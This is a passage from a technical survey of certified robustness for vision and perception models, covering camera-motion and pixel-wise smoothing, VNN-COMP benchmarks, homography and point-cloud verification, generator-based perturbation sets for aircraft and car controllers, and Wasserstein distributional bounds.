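Suppose the focal length f is 400 pixels, a box stands 2 metres away, and the wall behind it is 4 metres away. The camera moves 5 centimetres to the right. The box shifts left by 400 × 0.05/2 = 10 pixels and the wall by 5, so a strip of wall five pixels wide appears on one side of the box and another strip is hidden on the other side. A pixel at the edge of the box switches from the colour of the box to the colour of the wall.

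When software draws a scene from a list of points, this switch is instantaneous. DeepG and its successors can't bound such a pixel because they rely on a limit on how fast its value changes. A real sensor averages the light over each pixel, so the change is gradual, but in this example it is still complete after about 5 millimetres of movement.

### Voting over camera positions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) published the first certificates for this threat in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. They also used a robot simulator to build MetaRoom, a dataset of 20 indoor objects, each on a small table in an otherwise empty room. Each room has a point cloud, with points 2.5 millimetres apart, from which software can draw the view from any camera pose. The test set has 120 images, taken 2.8 metres from the centre of the room at six angles per object.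 Training poses differ from the test poses by at least 15°.

The method applies randomized smoothing to the camera instead of the pixels, so the votes come from views of the scene at many random poses around the original. Movements along one axis add up, so they are resolvable as defined in the previous section. The usual smoothing formula therefore gives the certified range, with σ as the standard deviation of the random movements.

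In the experiments, σ equalled the range to be certified, so the winning class needed about 84% of the votes. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 votes per image, so even a unanimous result certifies a movement of only about 2.6σ at 99% confidence.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-50. The last column gives the accuracy of the same network without voting, where an image counts as correct only if the network gets it right from each of 100 evenly spaced poses in the range.

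| Movement | Range | Clean accuracy with voting | Certified accuracy | Without voting, 100 poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards and backwards | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% | 77.5% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% | 63.3% |
| Up and down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% | 84.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

On every axis, the defence certifies more images than the undefended network classifies correctly under a simple search. TSS could not show this on ImageNet. Some of the differences are small, since a difference of 1.7 percentage points is only two images.

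The ranges are realistic for a robot, but the task is easy. Each class is a single object, in the same room in training and testing. Hu and colleagues also trained the networks with random movements matched to each axis. Their theorem allows combined movements with a fixed axis of rotation, but they tested only one axis at a time.

The larger obstacle comes at prediction time, when a robot has one photograph but the vote needs views from many poses. To get them, the robot must either have a point cloud of the scene in front of it or physically move its camera. Hu and colleagues tried moving the camera, using a robot arm, six objects and ten random poses per vote. For movements of up to 1.25 centimetres or 2.5°, voting raised accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points over the plain network. They did not compute certificates in that test.

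### Adding noise to the pixels instead

Hu, Liu and colleagues removed the need for random camera movements in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023). As in ordinary smoothing, the classifier takes a vote over its predictions on copies of a single photograph with random pixel noise added. Only the certification step uses the point cloud, and the views it needs can be rendered in advance.

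As in TSS's treatment of rotation, the certificate comes from a chain of ℓ2 balls around closely spaced images. The new part is a way to deal with jumps:

1. For each pixel, the method finds how far the camera can move while the same scene point stays visible there. It takes the shortest such distance over all pixels and points.
2. It draws the scene at camera poses no farther apart than that distance. Between two neighbouring poses, each pixel can then change at most once, so at any pose in between it has the value from one end or the other.
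3. Let D be the ℓ2 distance between the two neighbouring images. For an image in between, the squared distances to the two ends add up to D², because each pixel matches one end exactly. The nearer end is therefore at most D/√2 away.
4. If D/√2 is smaller than the certified radius at every pose, the answer is the same throughout the range.

For example, if D is 0.8, every intermediate image lies within 0.57 of one end. The radius of 0.64 from the first section's smoothing example would cover this gap.

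The abstract's figure of about 80% certified accuracy is relative to the result for camera motion smoothing. For movements of 10 millimetres towards or away from the object, pixel-wise smoothing certified 39.2% of the images, while camera motion smoothing certified 49.1% with the same base classifiers. At 20 millimetres, the figures were 30.0% and 47.5%. The 39.2% depends on a diffusion model that removes noise before classification. Without it, pixel-wise smoothing certified 22.3%.

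The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the shared classifiers had been trained for pixel noise. With training suited to camera movement, the 2022 paper certified 81.7% over ten times the range. At that range, pixel-wise smoothing without the diffusion model certified 14.2%.

The method also saves less computation than it appears to. For the 10-millimetre range, it used 3,500 views instead of 10,000, but it has to run the network on many noisy copies of each view and count the votes. If each view needed 10,000 copies, one certificate would take 35 million runs of the network.

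Hu and colleagues also give a version for a single view with depth measurements, such as those from a depth camera. It assumes that every hidden point stays close in the image to a visible point that is at least as near to the camera. The allowed gap must be less than half a pixel, because the formula subtracts twice that gap from the distance a point can move within its pixel, which is at most one pixel. The five-pixel strip of wall in the earlier example would break this assumption. This version therefore suits scenes where little comes into view and avoids the hardest part of the problem.

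### The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP

Both smoothing methods certify a vote among the network's predictions, with a small probability of error. In 2023, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a workshop paper from the same group, gave a deterministic guarantee. It bounds each pixel's value with linear functions of the camera's movement, and a standard verifier can use these bounds.

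The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP is simpler still. For each test case, its designers rendered the views across a small range of camera movement and recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel. The verifier must prove that a convolutional network with four or six layers gives the right answer for every image within these limits. The images have only 32 × 56 pixels.

These limits do not capture how pixels change together, like the box around a brightness change in the previous section, so most of the images they allow could not come from any camera position.

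The benchmark uses tiny movements to keep the boxes small, for example 10⁻⁵ metres forwards or backwards, or a yaw of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. From 2.8 metres away, moving the camera 10⁻⁵ metres forwards or backwards shifts a point at the edge of the image by about one ten-thousandth of a pixel. The robot-arm test used movements 1,250 times as large for position and 10,000 times as large for angle.

Verifiers now solve almost all of these cases. The 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues were:

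| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, Bright | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| PyRAT | 93 | 5 | 98% |
| NeuralSAT | 92 | 6 | 98% |
| NNV | 92 | 4 | 96% |
| n2v | 91 | 5 | 96% |
| CORA | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| nnenum | 50 | 2 | 52% |
| SobolBox | 0 | 4 | 4% |

The 93 proofs hold for the camera movement because the box contains every view in the range. The six counterexamples are weaker evidence because they may be combinations of pixel values that no camera pose produces.

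A verifier may not be necessary for such a small range. The rendering software changes the image only when some pixel switches to a different scene point, so moving the camera along one axis produces a finite set of images. Running the network on each one would give an exact answer. The benchmark is a reasonable test of how tools handle small boxes, but a score of 99% is not evidence that they can handle camera movement.

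Many tiny proofs could perhaps be joined to cover a useful range of movement. Covering 1.25 centimetres in either direction would take 1,250 ranges of this width, which is feasible if each proof takes seconds. Covering 2.5° of yaw either way would take 10,000 proofs, and allowing both movements at once would take 12.5 million for a single image.

### Flat scenes and runways

Traffic signs, road markings and runways are flat, which makes the problem much easier. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that maps each point of one image to a point of the other. No part of the surface hides another, so pixel values change continuously as the camera moves, and linear bounds work again.

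Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, used this to verify ordinary networks against changes in camera pose. The homography is

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where K holds the focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and movement, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface and d its distance from the camera. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, which then holds for any scene. Perspective still distorts the picture. With a focal length of 400 pixels, a yaw of 1° shifts the image by 7 pixels at the centre and by about 9 pixels at a point 200 pixels to one side.

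From the homography, Durand and colleagues compute piecewise linear bounds for each pixel with an improved version of the method by Batten and colleagues. A verifier called Venus then checks the network. They tested 100 images from each of three datasets, with these rates of proof:

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
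| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

On MNIST, the rate for yaw was 76% at 1° and fell to zero at 10°. These angles depend on an assumed focal length, because the digits were not photographed with a known camera.

The low rates may reflect weaknesses of the networks, as Durand and colleagues interpret them, but the results don't prove this. Venus is complete for the enclosure that the linear bounds describe, which contains images that no camera pose produces. A failure could therefore come from the network or from loose bounds. Splitting the range into smaller parts, which they recommend for large movements, would help to distinguish the two causes. On the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 checks across sideways, vertical and forward movement also timed out.

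Even when the scene is flat, turning the camera brings areas outside the original image into view, and the experimenter must choose how to fill them. The main experiments use black. On CIFAR-10 with a yaw of up to 2.5°, using a reflection of the image instead raised the rate from 34% to 42%.

The paper's most practical test is a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible during a landing approach. Only 16% of test images were certified for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°, and an aircraft on approach moves far more than that. The classifier was not trained for robustness, so these results may improve a lot. Other work on aircraft replaces the geometry with a neural network that generates runway images, which changes what the certificate covers.

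### Point clouds and lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a point cloud directly. Transforming a cloud is simpler than transforming an image, because there are no pixels to interpolate. A rotation about the vertical axis rotates each point's horizontal coordinates and leaves its height unchanged. Shearing shifts each point sideways in proportion to its height, and twisting rotates it by an angle proportional to its height.

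Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues introduced the deterministic verifier 3DCertify in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021). It adapts DeepG's idea to point clouds by bounding each point's coordinates with linear functions of the angle or other parameter. These bounds can be much tighter than constant ones. If a point at (1, 0) rotates by up to 10° either way, its second coordinate is sin θ, which stays within 0.0009 of θ (in radians), whereas constant bounds would have to allow the whole range from −0.17 to 0.17. 3DCertify also replaces DeepG's search for the best linear bounds with a faster calculation that takes constant time per point.

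Chu, Li and Li extended transformation-specific smoothing to point clouds in *TPC* (2022). Two rotations or two twists about the same axis add up exactly, as do two shears in the same direction, so the method can use random angles or shears instead of pixel noise. They tested PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, on three-dimensional models of objects in 40 classes. Their probabilistic certificates hold with 99.9% confidence and, unlike those of 3DCertify, don't depend on the network's architecture. They also certified a network that labels the parts of an object point by point.

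For pure rotation, a designer can avoid much of the certification work by building a network whose output doesn't depend on orientation, for instance one that uses only the distances between points. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses such symmetries to certify robustness to more changes than smoothing alone would.

All these certificates cover transformations of a point cloud that has already been recorded. If a real lidar unit moves, its pulses hit different points and reach surfaces that were hidden, so the occlusion problem applies again. The certificates therefore suit an object in an unusual orientation with all its points measured, but not scans taken from a car driving past it. They also don't cover an attacker who uses a laser to add false points.

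More recent work certifies outputs other than class labels, which are not enough for a car that combines a camera with lidar. Researchers have used smoothing to guarantee that, for rotations within a set range such as 10°, such a system still detects another car and predicts a box that overlaps sufficiently with the true one. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds the actions that a robot may take when its camera view changes. It cites work by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff from the same year that bounds the camera pose a system estimates from an image. Bounds on actions are closer to what a robot's owner needs, since a small error in the estimated pose may not lead to a harmful movement.

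## Shifts described by a generative model

Nobody has an exact formula for how snow changes a photograph of a street, or for how one person's handwriting differs from another's. The methods for rotation and camera movement need such a formula or a model of the scene. Where neither exists, researchers can train a neural network on examples of the change and take the images it produces as the perturbation set. The method has four steps:

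1. Collect pairs of images, each with an original and a changed version of the same scene.
2. Train a generator G that takes the original and a short list of numbers, the code, and produces a changed image. Different codes give different versions, such as light or heavy snow.
3. Fix an original image x* and a radius δ. The perturbation set is S = { G(x*, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.
4. Connect the generator's output to the classifier's input and treat the two as one network. The code is now the only input that varies, so a verifier can check a small ball of codes.

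Semantify-NN used the same construction for colour and rotation, with extra layers written by hand. Here the extra layers come from training.

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) built their generators as conditional variational autoencoders. During training, one network takes an original image and its changed version and compresses the difference into a code. A second network takes only the original and predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for the code. The generator rebuilds the changed image from the original and the code, and a penalty keeps the first network's codes close to the second's prediction. After training, the first network is no longer needed, and the perturbation set contains the images generated from codes μ(x*) + σ(x*)·z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

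Wong and Kolter prove that if the training loss is low enough, some code within a bounded radius reproduces the changed image with bounded error. In the ideal limit, the error goes to zero and the radius becomes that of a ball holding a chosen share of normally distributed codes. For a share of 95%, the radius is 1.96 if the code has one variable and about 3.9 if it has eight. They add that real autoencoders may never reach this limit.

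### Why sigmoid outputs are hard to bound

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used these generators for deterministic verification. The main obstacle was the generator's last layer. Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which turns any number into a pixel value between 0 and 1. An MNIST generator has 784 of these sigmoids, and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072.

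A verifier can enclose a sigmoid between two straight lines, as it does with a ReLU. Suppose the sigmoid's input v lies between −4 and 4. One standard upper line starts on the curve at −4 and touches it again further right. At v = −2, this line is at 0.31, while the sigmoid is at 0.12. The relaxation therefore allows a pixel 48 brightness levels lighter than the generator would produce at that input, and similar errors occur at hundreds of other pixels.

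Splitting on the sign of the input removes this kind of error for a ReLU, but no finite number of splits removes it for a sigmoid. The verifiers that Wu and colleagues compared their method against computed their linear bounds once and could not tighten them if the proof failed.

Their method tightens the bounds only where a failed proof shows that it's necessary:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines and run an existing verifier, in their case Marabou.
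2. If the verifier finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise the verifier returns a candidate counterexample. Compare each pixel value in it with the sigmoid's true value.
4. If they all match, the counterexample is real. If some don't, add a bound with a bend at the true value for each of those pixels, up to a limit, and run the verifier again.

In the example, the candidate might have v = −2 and a pixel value of 0.30. A new upper bound can rise from the sigmoid at v = −4 to the true point (−2, 0.12) with slope 0.05, then continue with slope 0.21. This bound stays above the sigmoid everywhere but excludes the false candidate.

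Each bend gives the verifier two cases, as a ReLU does, so adding bends to every sigmoid from the start would create far too many cases. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this and found it much slower. They instead allow at most 30 new bounds in the first round and double the limit each round after that.

Refinement gave a modest gain. The team measured the largest δ that each method could prove within 20 minutes per check, averaged over 100 images. For one pair of networks and a shear of MNIST digits, a single pass of linear bounds reached 0.104, branch and bound without refinement 0.139, and the full method 0.157. For fog on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. Across all ten pairs of generator and classifier, refinement increased the largest provable δ by roughly 5% to 13% over branch and bound alone, but took about two to twenty times as long.

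### Certified rates for ten shifts

Wu and colleagues then tested ordinarily trained classifiers on ten combinations of dataset and shift. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images were certified.

| Data and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
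| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare. A code radius of 0.5 does not correspond to a fixed angle or fog density, because each generator learns its own scale and σ(x*) changes that scale for every image. The low rate for rotation may mean that the classifier is fragile, that the bounds are loose, or that 0.5 corresponds to a large angle.

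These radii are also small compared with the ones in Wong and Kolter's theorem. The generator's codes are drawn from a normal distribution, so a ball of radius 0.1 contains at most 8% of them and a ball of radius 0.5 at most 38%, and far less if several variables matter. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a well-trained generator captures the shift, but not that the certified part of the set does.

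Wu and colleagues produced all ten shifts, including the fog, with code adapted from a standard collection of image corruptions, so none came from photographs of real weather, despite the paper's title. For brightness or rotation, a certificate based on the formula is more useful because its range has a physical meaning. Wong and Kolter did learn one set from real photographs of the same scenes under different lighting. They certified networks that label each part of such a scene, but used randomized smoothing, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

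Training made a large difference to the certified rates. For the MNIST shear, Wu and colleagues compared four methods on 500 correctly classified images each:

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, generated images | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
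| Adversarial (ℓp) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| With examples of the shift | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation aims to learn features that predict the label equally well in several training environments. It matched adversarial training in accuracy on generated images but had half the certified rate at δ = 0.1. The team concludes that the resulting network is much less robust, but it may only be harder to verify. The result in the last row is encouraging because knowing the shift in advance raised the certified rate by 24 points over ordinary training and hardly lowered standard accuracy.

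### The shear benchmark in VNN-COMP

The Marabou team turned the shear experiment into a VNN-COMP benchmark of 72 cases. In each, the verifier must prove that an MNIST classifier correctly labels every image the generator produces from a ball of codes. The joined network has 792 inputs, 784 for the pixels of the original image and eight for the code.

In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, six tools solved all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for eight. The average time limit was five minutes, a quarter of what the original experiments allowed. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier used to identify benchmarks that have become too easy, solved 61. Sigmoid outputs are therefore no longer a serious obstacle at this size, and the benchmark leaves little room to measure further progress. However, MNIST generators are small, so success on them doesn't show whether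 the method would work for street photographs.

### An aircraft steered by generated images

A generator can also stand in for a camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used one in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* to verify a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway. The network takes an 8 × 16-pixel greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A simple rule turns these estimates into a steering angle φ.

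The generator has four inputs. Two are the state variables p and θ, and the other two together encode whatever else varies in the picture, such as the positions of the centre line's dashes. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network that maps these four numbers, rather than 128 pixels, to a steering angle.

Correct steering at one moment isn't enough, since what matters is where the aircraft ends up. Its state changes according to

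p ← p + vΔt·sin θ, θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt·tan φ,

where v is the speed (5 m/s), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and Δt the time step. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree high. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all codes. The equations then give a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell that the rectangle touches counts as reachable.

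They repeated this step, starting from all positions on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. The set of reachable cells stopped changing after 16 seconds and lay near the centre line. They also proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states. The analysis was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

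Counting whole cells makes the reachable set too large, and the error grows with each step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces this error by joining two control steps into one larger network before rounding to cells. The final set had 240 cells, compared with 661 for the earlier method.

They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. With a control step of only 0.05 seconds, the proof fails because rounding moves a nearly stopped car into the next cell at every step until it appears to reach the obstacle. Analysing one step at a time proved no state safe, while analysing three steps at a time proved 2,669 of 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463 cells, and the remaining 38.7% were left undecided.

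In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett resolved all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes from the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs depended on working backwards from the crash states to show that the car could not reach them. The computation took 1,043 hours on H100 graphics processors, nearly all of it for cells that the earlier method had left unresolved.

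The generator of Cai and colleagues has four code variables, and their analysis limits each to ±0.01. If the codes followed a standard normal distribution in training, as is common, less than 1% of each variable's values fall in that range. The proof would then cover hardly any change in the appearance of the scene, although it covers almost every distance and speed.

Two more VNN-COMP benchmarks come from these systems:

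- **LinearizeNN** uses the taxiing network and asks whether its output stays within a margin of a simple linear approximation. Nine tools solved all 60 cases in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.
- **cGAN** asks a generator for a vehicle at a given distance and checks whether a second network estimates nearly the same distance from the image. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some use vision transformers. The two best tools solved 20 of 21 cases, proving eight and refuting 12.

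The second network in cGAN is the discriminator, which was trained alongside the generator, so even a proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other.

### Do real images fall inside the learned set?

Every certificate in this section depends on how well the generator matches reality. The learned set may include pictures that no camera would take, or leave out real ones.

Wu and colleagues point out that unrealistic images are easier to notice than missing ones, because a failed proof can produce an image to inspect. In their early results, Katz and colleagues found that the generator often produced visible artefacts for codes near the edge of the range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This is a reasonable repair, but it also makes the property easier to prove. They checked that the smaller range did not significantly reduce coverage of their training images.

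To find images missing from the generator's output, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to search all codes for the image closest to each training image at the same aircraft state. The share of training images within a chosen distance of their closest match measures recall. With this test, they found a serious fault in one of their two generators, which drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line and not the dashes. A proof based on that generator would have left out a large part of the runway, so they used the other one.

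Wong and Kolter ran a similar search over codes for each of their learned sets. The last column of the table shows the error when the code comes from the network that takes both images as input.

| Learned set | Error for the best code in the set | Average error for random codes | Error when the encoder sees both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation, translation and skew | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
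| CIFAR-10, common corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Photographs, real lighting changes | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

An ℓp ball has an error of zero on this test because it contains every image it is meant to cover. If the value of 0.005 for CIFAR-10 is a mean squared error for pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical difference is 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels, which is more than twice the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A classifier could therefore be correct on the whole learned set and still fail on a real image near it.

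Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on images held out from training. They also trained a new kind of generator, which they call a stochastic world model. Its code variables are physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range, and the training data include the true value of each condition. The table shows the root mean square error and the structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images.

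| System | Generator | Parameters | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

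Akinwande and colleagues completely solved the braking problem that used the least faithful generator in the table, which has a similarity of 0.449. With their own colour model, they have settled about 82% of the cells so far, and they had to replace the original perception network with a convolutional one that is easier to verify.

Named conditions are probably the more important advance. With a world model, an engineer can read the covered range of lighting directly and see that a condition such as snow is missing, whereas nobody can tell which weather or lighting a box of an ordinary generator's codes includes. The analysis also lets the conditions change independently at every control step, although real lighting rarely jumps 20 times a second. This is sound, but the analysis may fail to prove some properties that hold under realistic conditions.

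Average errors still don't measure coverage, because the average can stay low even if one type of scene is missing. Both teams therefore also compared the perception network's estimates on real and generated frames. This comparison is closer to what matters for safety, since a visible difference in the sky may have no effect on the estimated distance. But it only tests samples, and the "real" frames in both studies came from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

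More realistic generators would help, but they are harder to verify. The overview of camera substitutes by Akinwande and colleagues lists adversarial networks, autoencoders, geometric models and world models, but not diffusion models, which many current image generators use. A diffusion model usually starts from noise with as many values as the image and runs a large network many times to remove the noise. Joining it to the network being verified would produce a very deep network, and the code, which is now the starting noise, would no longer be short.

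A verifier could also add a margin around the learned set. If every real image lies within an ℓ2 distance r of some generated image, a proof that covers all generated images and any change to them of size up to r also covers the real ones. Katz and colleagues suggest combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, however, an error of 0.005 per value corresponds to an r of about 3.9, while the strongest deterministic CIFAR-10 result in the first section had a radius of 0.14. The generators would have to become far more accurate before verifiers could cover such a margin.

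The distance r can only be estimated from a sample. If 10,000 randomly chosen images that were not used in training all lie within r, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.03% of further images from the same conditions lie outside it. The 10,000 images of Katz and colleagues can't support this bound, because the generator was trained on them. They also come from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the team leaves other weather and times of day to future work.

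## Changes in the population of inputs

A company may test a sign recogniser on photographs from one country and sell it in another, where it snows more and the signs occur in different proportions. The new photographs aren't altered copies of particular old ones, so no ball or curve around a test image describes the change. A certificate for this threat covers a set of populations instead of a set of inputs. It gives an upper bound on

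max E_Q[loss], over all populations Q with D(P, Q) ≤ ρ,

where P is the population that supplied the test data, E_Q is the average over Q, D is a distance between populations and ρ is the largest shift allowed. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, its average is the error rate.

The guarantee is about averages and promises nothing about a single input. A network with a certified error rate of at most 10% may fail on every photograph taken in a tunnel, provided these make up no more than a tenth of the population. (The VNN-COMP shear benchmark from the previous section goes by the name dist-shift, but it certifies single inputs.)

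### The Wasserstein distance between populations and between images

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average cost of turning one population into another:

W(P, Q) = min E[cost(x, z)],

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing inputs x from P with inputs z from Q. The cost is often the ℓ2 distance between two images. If half the images move by 0.2 and the rest stay as they are, the two populations are at most 0.1 apart. An attacker with an average budget can therefore leave the well-protected images alone and spend everything on the fragile ones. Limiting the largest move instead of the average leads back to the per-input threat model of the earlier sections, as Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes.

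The same formula can also measure the distance between two images. The distance is then how far brightness must travel across the picture to turn one image into the other. If a black image has one white pixel, moving that pixel ten places produces a change ten times as large by this measure as moving it one place, while the ℓ∞ distance is the same for both.

This gives another per-input threat model, in which an attacker moves brightness around within one image. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) was the first certified defence designed for it. It adds random noise to the flow of brightness between pixels, so that an existing ℓ1 certificate applies. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports that the same defence, used on time series, helped a little against small attacks but gave no reasonable protection at a distance of about 0.06. The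 rest of this section concerns distances between populations.

### The dual bound

There are infinitely many populations within distance ρ, so nobody can check them one by one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, build on a formula that replaces them with a single number γ and one search per data point:

max over W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[ max over z of (loss(z) − γ·cost(z, x)) ] }.

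The number γ is the penalty per unit of movement, and the inner maximum is the highest value of the loss minus the total penalty that an attacker can reach from input x. The right-hand side is an upper bound for every γ. Moving x to z gives a loss of at most the inner maximum plus γ times the size of the move. The average size is at most ρ, so the average loss is at most γρ plus the average inner maximum. According to the formula, the best γ makes this bound exact.

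Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with a quarter of the population at each of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The classifier classifies all of them correctly but misclassifies any input that moves to 0 or below. The cost is the distance moved, and ρ is 0.5. An input at x must move a distance of x to cause an error, so its inner maximum is 1 − γx, or 0 if that is negative.

| γ | γρ | Average inner maximum | Bound on the error rate |
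|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The smallest bound is 37.5%, and an attacker can reach it. Moving all the inputs at 1 down to 0 uses half the budget, and moving half of the inputs at 2 down to 0 uses the rest. Together, these moves make 25% + 12.5% = 37.5% of the answers wrong. If each input could move by at most 0.5, no answer would change, because even the nearest inputs must move by 1 to cause an error. An average budget therefore allows a stronger attacker than a per-input budget of the same size.

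### Smooth losses and small shifts

For a neural network, the inner maximum is the hard part to compute. Finding it is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and gradient ascent may stop at a lower local maximum, in which case the computed value is no longer an upper bound.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this by requiring a smooth loss, which rules out ReLUs but allows activation functions without a kink. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient, and let the cost be the squared ℓ2 distance. If γ is at least L, the penalty curves more strongly than the loss can, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

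This condition limits the certificate to small shifts. The inner maximum is never below the original loss, so the bound is at least the original average loss plus Lρ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound becomes useless once ρ reaches 1/L, and L tends to be large for deep networks.

Sinha and colleagues' main experiment used a small convolutional network on MNIST with γ of about 0.37. The network kept at least 99% accuracy on clean digits. For shifts near the size used in training, the bound was close to the worst loss they could find on test data. However, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images. The plotted bound also leaves out a term for sampling error, which they say may be too large for security-critical use. Without that term, the formula bounds the loss only for shifts of the particular test set, not for shifts of the population it was drawn from.

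### Using certificates for single inputs

A per-input certificate also implies a population certificate, even if the loss is not smooth. If inputs move by at most ρ on average, at most a fraction ρ/R of them can move farther than R, so certified accuracy at radius R can fall by at most ρ/R.

TSS, discussed in an earlier section, certified 70% of ImageNet test images against brightness shifts of up to 40%. If a new population consists of shifted copies of the old images and the average shift is 4%, at most 4/40, or 10%, of the images can have shifted by more than 40%, so at least 60% of the answers will be correct, apart from sampling error. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar ratio, of the average shift to a per-path radius, in its guarantee for the paths of a moving system.

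Chu's method refines this idea. It takes the largest rise in loss within distance t of any data point, as a function of t, and draws the smallest concave curve above it. The height of that curve at ρ bounds the increase in average loss. In the one-dimensional example, the rise jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 1, so the concave curve is a straight line up to that point and gives a bound of 50%. Chu also derives a lower bound on the worst case, which is 26% here. The true worst case is 37.5%.

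The loss needn't be smooth or even continuous, an advantage over earlier methods. For a deep network, though, finding the largest rise in the loss near a data point is itself a verification problem. Chu therefore bounds that rise layer by layer, using rules that also cover the attention layers of transformers.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler bound, the original average loss plus ρ times a Lipschitz constant for the network and loss together. The theorem is wrong as stated. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the bound implies that its error rate can't rise. But if the population goes from 90% cats to 50% cats, its error rate rises from 10% to 50%. The proof compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same label.

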